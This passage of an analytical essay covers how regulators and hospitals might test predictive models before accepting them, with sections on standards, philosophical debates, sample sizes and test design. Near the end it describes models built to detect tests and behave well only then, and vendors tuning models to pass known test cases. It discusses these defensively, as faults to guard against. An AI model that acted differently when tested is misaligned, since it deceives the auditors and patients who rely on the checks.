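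Article 15 doesn't specify how to test any of this, so a developer could reasonably argue that a few tests with noisy inputs are enough. Article 9 requires developers to test a system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, which amounts to an acceptance criterion, although developers choose the thresholds themselves. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the expected accuracy and robustness and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them, which comes close to defining a domain of applicability.

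The Act covers input dependence mostly through documentation requirements. The technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, including "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" means inputs, this calls for something like an importance score. It could also mean the model's internal settings, and describing those would reveal little about why one applicant scores higher than another.

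These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Slow progress on technical standards was a main reason for the delay. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards, including some on accuracy and robustness, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A developer who follows an official harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards will therefore largely determine whether Article 15 means demanding tests off the training distribution or a few routine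 ones. Without them, developers have to work out for themselves what level of robustness is appropriate.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It is guidance for companies seeking approval for systems that assist or work alongside people, such as pilots. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications on the trustworthiness of AI.

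The concept paper bases its approach on an operational design domain, a domain of applicability for a machine in use. For a camera system that finds the runway, the domain might include the distance and angle of approach, the light and the visibility. Developers state the range and distribution of each condition and how the conditions depend on one another. For example, the system might be approved for approaches from 5 km in clear air but only from 2 km in haze. A list of separate ranges would wrongly include an approach from 5 km in haze, just as it would include the 30-year-old on dialysis.

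Developers check that small changes to the inputs don't cause large changes in the output anywhere in the domain. They also test the model in adverse conditions, including corner cases and inputs outside the domain. In service, the system should monitor its inputs and alert the user when an input falls outside the domain. EASA also expects explanations of the system's outputs, suited to the needs of engineers and of pilots.

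The stated domain is useful even if nobody can interpret the model, because testers can use it to decide which conditions to test and pilots can use it to decide when to stop trusting the system. But monitoring whether the system is still inside that domain works only for conditions the system can measure.

### Which texts ask for which checks

The table compares the main texts. Whether regulators would be justified in making such checks a general condition of acceptance is a separate question.

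| Text | Status | Input dependence | Off-distribution behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking guidance, 2011 | Guidance, replaced in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| US banking guidance, 2026 | Guidance | Optional, through interpretability measures | No, apart from tests on later data |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and regulations | Binding | Yes, for older applicants' age and the reasons for rejections | No |
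| OECD principles for (Q)SAR models | International principles | If possible, through a mechanism | Yes |
| REACH, Annex XI | Binding | No | Yes, for each substance |
| FDA draft on devices, 2025 | Guidance | Mainly as a description of the model | In part, through independent data and patient groups |
| FDA draft on drug decisions, 2025 | Guidance | Depends on the plan for the model | Depends on the plan for the model |
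| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | In part, through documentation | In part, through general robustness |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Guidance | Yes | Yes |

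## Whether such checks should be a condition of acceptance

REACH already makes one such check, of the model's domain, a condition of use, whereas US bank regulators dropped their advice on extreme inputs in 2026. The case for a general precondition has four premises:

1. In use, the model will meet data unlike its training data.
2. Its held-out scores leave open how it will respond to them.
3. Tests of input dependence and off-distribution behaviour supply some of the missing evidence.
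4. When errors can do serious harm, whoever deploys the model has to show that it is fit for use.

If all four hold, the deployer should run the tests first and use the model only if it passes.

### How strong the premises are

Hospitals and lenders can assume their data will change. EuroSCORE's overestimate of deaths after heart surgery, for example, grew over ten years of ordinary use. This assumption is weaker for a camera that inspects one machine part under a fixed lamp. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) proposes five indicators for telling such settings apart: whether relationships hold over time, whether they hold elsewhere, how much data there is for the model's complexity, how objective the outcome labels are, and how much researchers know about causes. Medicine, finance and policy mostly count as shifting, and physics and games as stable.

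Lukas also counts weather forecasting among the fields with stable laws. Yet FourCastNet, trained without strong cyclones, failed on Category 5 storms even though the physics hadn't changed. The premise therefore has to cover rare cases that the training data leave out, as well as change.

Models A and B have identical scores but give opposite answers for an unusual scan, which logically establishes the second premise. In practice, a tester often knows a little more than the scores. For instance, predictions from decision trees stay constant outside the training range, and good results at ten varied hospitals make a terrible result at an eleventh less likely.

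The third premise is the easiest to dispute. In the 2026 audit of stroke models, a language model found nearly all the planted flaws, but it also reported problems in most of the sound models. Even a real fault may not predict harm. To test this directly, researchers could run the checks on a hundred models with the same AUC and see whether the ones that fail do worse at new hospitals. Experiments with planted flaws can't settle this, because the experimenters choose how large the flaws are. Some failures don't need such a test, though. If changing a label printed on a scan changes the diagnosis, the diagnosis is wrong for at least one version of the scan.

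The fourth premise is a value judgement. Rudin supports it by arguing that the companies that profit from a model don't suffer the consequences of its errors. A prisoner can serve years too long because of a typing mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score is unaffected. The best reply is that rejecting or delaying a good model also does harm.

Some arithmetic shows when that reply wins. Suppose one model in ten is flawed, a sound model does an amount of good b, and a flawed one does an amount of harm h. At the rates in the stroke audit, a simple rejection rule would stop 94% of flawed models and 25% of sound ones. The expected value of using every model is 0.9b − 0.1h. With the rule it is

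$$0.9 \times 0.75\,b - 0.1 \times 0.06\,h = 0.675\,b - 0.006\,h,$$

which is better only if h is more than about 2.4 times b. If experts reviewed the rejections and cut the share of sound models lost to 5%, without letting more flawed ones through, the rule would pay off once h exceeded about half of b. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that the checks prevent more harm than they cause. This is plausible for a model that decides who goes home from hospital and much less so for one that sorts a doctor's inbox.

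### Accuracy alone

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical models to be explainable. He used cases like aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises his view that medical knowledge is full of gaps, that doctors often can't say why a treatment works, and that empirically demonstrated accuracy matters most. On this view, rejecting a more accurate model because nobody can interpret it would lead to missed diagnoses and needless tests.

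Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the comparison with drugs is misguided. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. The comparison also seems weak because aspirin acts on bodies that are much the same everywhere, whereas a model's performance depends on how each hospital keeps its records as well. Good results for a model therefore transfer less well to other hospitals.

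London objects to demanding explanations, however, and most of the checks aren't explanations. A tester can switch the printed mark on a few hundred scans and count how often the diagnosis changes without having a theory of why it does. London is closer to supporting preconditions than opposing them, since he wants developers to find the conditions outside which accuracy breaks down and hospitals to use each model only for tasks it has been validated for.

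Other philosophers want explanations, which tests cannot give. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes a Validation View from an Explanation View. On the Validation View, a doctor may use a black box's output if the model has met the usual standards for drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, the doctor must also have an explanation of why the model gave that output. Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient make together. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque model recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She asks why this is better than the alternatives, and her doctor can only say that the model is usually right.

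An acceptance test would not help this doctor, because it establishes that a model is fit for use without explaining any one recommendation. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions. The argument therefore supports asking for explanations in addition to tests when patients share in the decision, and it gives no reason to skip the tests.

### Explanations that mislead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took nearly the opposite position in 2021. As Holm reports, they see a use for explanation methods in developing models but would not rely on them to justify individual predictions. They want rigorous validation instead, "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible". One of their reasons is that a heat map shows which part of an image was important to a network's output, but not which feature of that part. A radiologist who sees a red patch over the lung tends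 to assume that the network responded to the same shadow she noticed.

Other work supports them. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes explanations of finished models as unstable and of limited fidelity. Adebayo's blinded participants also often failed to reject faulty models.

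This objection is strong against showing heat maps to doctors but much weaker against acceptance tests. Cinà and colleagues point out that Ghassemi's team accept explanation methods for describing a model in general. They also think explanations of single predictions are easier to judge when each input has a clear meaning, like a glucose level, than when the inputs are pixels. They reject the choice between validation and explanation, since a developer can do both. Trials are slow and expensive, so using explanation methods to rule out clinically implausible models beforehand can save effort.

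Validation in many populations can also miss a fault that a query would find. If every participating hospital prints the mark on the same kinds of scans, model B will pass at all of them, and only an invented scan will expose the fault.

### Using a simpler model instead

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* takes one supporting example from a credit-scoring competition with about 10,000 loan applicants. It reports an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806 for a readable model built from ten small scores, while the best black boxes reached 73% and 0.80. The difference is too small to mean much, but Rudin only has to show that the readable model does as well as the black boxes.

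Complicated models are also more prone to data-entry errors. The COMPAS risk score uses 137 factors that people enter by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, a survey has a 75% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁷) of containing at least one error.

Rudin considers two rules. The stricter would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin concedes that the strict rule could drive companies away from useful work if applied too broadly.

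A readable model still needs testing. The readable pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression. But readability makes some checks easier. Anyone can work out how a three-rule model responds to every possible input without querying it. The strict rule also depends on what "equally well" means. If regulators compare the models only on held-out data, they will miss the same differences as before, so the comparison should include the stress tests.

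Lukas separately argues for simpler models because they lose less performance when the data change. In 1.35 million loan records, as the economy changed, AUC fell by 0.039 for a transformer and by 0.020 for boosted trees, but rose by 0.020 for a logistic regression with eight inputs. A second comparison tested models that predicted death, using 68,546 intensive-care stays.

| AUC | Neural network | Logistic regression |
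|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| After the change | 0.760 | 0.739 |
| Worst result | 0.740 | 0.716 |

Lukas judges the logistic regression better because its score hardly changed. But the neural network would still have ranked a hospital's patients slightly better after the change, and the network's worst result was better too. The 0.954 was measured on training data, so part of the drop is probably overfitting that held-out data would have revealed.

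Lukas then compares the five indicators with published results from 15 fields and finds that they point to the better kind of model in 13. Lukas rightly calls this synthesis exploratory, because the fields are not a representative sample. In one of the two exceptions, predicting which psychiatric patients will return to hospital, the complex model did better on held-out data, but it relied on administrative patterns, such as medication times that followed the nurses' shift changes. Editing the timestamps, as D'Amour and colleagues did, might well have exposed this. On this evidence, it seems better to test complex models than to ban them, and to choose the simpler model when both pass and perform about equally.

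### What queries can justify

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that understanding how a model works is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it, and that being able to run it at will is both. Trust, on this account, is always trust that the model will do something in particular. Shen writes this as a contract,

$$C = \big(P_{\text{con}},\ \{T_i\},\ S\big),$$

where $P_{\text{con}}$ is the distribution of cases that the contract covers, each task $T_i$ is a computable measure of the model's behaviour on data, and S is a rule that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The user wants to know the probability that S = 1, given the evidence. Query access is sufficient because someone who can run the model on any data can collect evidence about any such contract. Shen's case for calling it necessary is an analogy with software. A programmer can trust a short program after reading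 it, but for a long one, good practice also requires running tests.

The argument that queries are sufficient holds only in principle. A tester with plenty of cases from $P_{\text{con}}$ can estimate the model's performance directly. Without them, Shen says, the tester has to infer it from substitute data, and the result is only as good as the resemblance between those data and cases from $P_{\text{con}}$. For example, a bank that wants to know how its model will perform in the next recession has no cases from that recession.

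Shen accepts that reading a model can be enough, without queries, when both the model and the contract are simple. Shen also grants that looking inside a model can reveal failures with little or no data. For example, if a network recognises pictures of chocolate sauce by the spoon, we can predict without collecting more pictures that it will probably fail on sauce without a spoon. But Shen also cites experiments in which people relied more on a transparent model than on a black box even when the transparent one performed worse.

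The contract is the most useful part of the paper for a buyer. Writing a contract means stating which cases it covers, which behaviour matters and what counts as passing, and together these outline an acceptance test.

### Writing the criteria

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that predicts sepsis, and doctors will treat patients whose predicted risk is above 10%. The hospital's criteria for accepting the model might include these four.

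| Claim | Test | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks this hospital's patients well | Run it on new patients without showing doctors the results, then wait for the outcomes | The lower 95% confidence limit of the AUC is above 0.75 |
| The ward and the time of day don't affect treatment | Change them in 299 records | No change breaks the tolerance |
| A higher lactate level never lowers the risk | Raise it step by step in 299 records | No drop exceeds one percentage point |
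| It declines to predict for patients outside its domain | Invent 299 such patients | It declines at least 280 of them |

Declining 280 of 299 gives a rate of 94%, with a lower confidence limit just above 90%. The hospital should also ask its staff which changes are likely in the next few years, such as a new blood analyser or treatment protocol, and write a claim about each.

Tolerances should depend on the decisions the model will affect. If the hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 10%, changing the ward input so that a patient's risk moves from 11% to 9% leaves the patient untreated, while a move from 52% to 48% doesn't affect treatment. A fixed limit of three points would allow the first change and reject the second. A rule against any crossing of the threshold would be too strict, because a trivial change can move a patient at 9.99% across it. The hospital could instead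 count a change as a violation only if it crosses 10% and is larger than one point.

It also has to set the limits before anyone sees the results. Someone who already knows the largest drop was 1.3 points can easily be convinced that 1.5 would have been a reasonable limit.

### How many cases to test

The formula that Cheon and colleagues use to show that a prediction is fixed also gives the number of cases an acceptance test needs for a chosen violation rate and confidence level. For example, 299 independent cases without a violation support a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

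| Violation rate to rule out | Clean cases for 95% confidence | Clean cases for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A test that allows no violations can reject good models. With 299 cases, a model with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time. If the tester uses 628 cases and allows two violations, a model with a rate of 1% still has a 5% chance of passing, but the model with a rate of 0.1% now passes 97% of the time. The larger test is clearly better when extra queries are easy to run.

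The guarantee covers only the kind of inputs that the tester sampled. Model B could pass 299 tests in which the tester rotates a scan by one degree, but these tests would not show how it responds to the printed mark. A failure rate below 1% among last year's patients could also include every patient in a group that makes up 0.5% of them. If that group matters, it needs its own 299 cases, so ten such groups need 2,990. The tester can reach these numbers by inventing patients, even for groups that the hospital rarely sees.

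The cases must be independent too. A tester might make 300 cases by taking 30 patients and making ten slightly different versions of each record. If all the versions of a patient's record always give the same result, the test has only 30 independent cases, and finding no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

Random samples still miss rare faults, so the hospital can add a search for the worst violation. Before running the search, it should decide how large a violation must be, and how realistic the patient that produces it must be, for the model to fail the check.

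### Many criteria and many attempts

With 20 criteria, a sound model has 20 chances to fail by bad luck. If it has a 98% chance of passing each one, and the tests are independent, it passes them all only 67% of the time. Loosening every limit would reduce these failures but let flawed models through. Using larger samples and allowing a few violations avoids both problems.

Adding criteria doesn't make it easier for a bad model to pass. A model that exceeds the limit on one criterion has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20.

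Repeated attempts make it easier for a flawed model to pass. If a vendor submits 20 models that each break an expectation in 1% of cases, the chance that at least one gets through 299 cases without breaking it is about 64%. The chance is the same if the vendor submits one model 20 times with a new sample each time. A hospital that wants to keep the overall risk at 5% over 20 attempts can allow only a 0.25% risk on each, which requires 597 clean cases. It therefore needs to know how many attempts the vendor has made, including private ones with the same test.

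### Training to the test

Reusing the same cases is worse. If a model violates an expectation in 5% of cases, the first run of 299 cases will show about 15 violations. A developer who sees which cases failed can adjust the model until those 15 come out right. The model then passes the same test, although it may still fail in about 5% of other cases.

Rudin argues that a rating people can game is probably badly designed, because improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. Some acceptance criteria meet this standard. For example, if a hospital requires that predicted risk never fall as lactate rises, a developer who builds that rule into the model just to pass the check has still done what the hospital wanted.

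A model can pass a test without meeting the wider requirement that the test stands for. Switching the mark printed in the corner of a scan is one way to check that a diagnosis doesn't depend on anything irrelevant. A developer who knows about this test can crop that corner out of every scan, and the model may still rely on the type of scanner. The hospital can safely publish its claims and tolerances, but it should keep the test cases secret, draw new ones for each attempt, and leave a few kinds of change unannounced.

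### Models that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A vendor could do something similar with a predictive model, as the classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP showed. Shen treats a model as a deterministic function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but such a function can still return good predictions for inputs that look like tests and bad ones for the rest.

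Hospital staff can check that the model in use is the one they tested. They save a random sample of inputs and outputs from ordinary use, then send the same inputs to the copy that passed. If all 299 inputs in the sample give identical outputs, the two models differ on fewer than 1% of ordinary cases, with 95% confidence. This check would detect an unannounced update, which is probably a more common problem than fraud.

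Replaying cases on a copy of the model can't reveal whether the model detects tests, because the copy would detect them too. To guard against this, staff have to mix realistic test cases in with those of real patients. Even this would miss a well-hidden trigger, so the hospital has to rely on other protections against a dishonest maker, such as contractual liability or oversight of the model's training.

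### What follows a failure

The plan should also state what happens if the model fails a check. The expectation behind the check may be wrong, as a rule that risk always rises with heart rate would be, so someone other than the vendor first has to decide whether the model is at fault. The vendor can argue that the model is right, but should have to support this with patient outcomes.

If it is a fault, the hospital can reject the model, ask for a repair or restrict its use. Suppose 12 of 299 patients show violations and all 12 are over 85. Limiting the model to patients aged 85 or younger is sensible, but the hospital chose that limit after seeing the results, so it needs a new sample of 299 patients in that age range to support it. A repaired model needs new samples for every criterion, because retraining can change responses that were fine before.

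The hospital could also give the model less influence. Shen suggests choosing a level on a ten-step scale, from human control to full automation, based on the evidence and the possible consequences of errors. This safeguard is weaker if doctors tend to accept the model's advice.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for outcomes. Testing twenty criteria, with 299 cases each and two queries per case, takes about 12,000 queries, or a little over three hours at one per second. Experts may need several days to write the expectations. Collecting outcomes takes months, and a trial may take years, so it makes sense to run the query tests first and keep the slower methods for models that pass.

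How much the delay harms patients depends on what the hospital uses in the meantime. If it already has an older risk score, it should run the same tests on that score, because rejecting a new model for one fault while keeping an untested old one may not make patients any safer.
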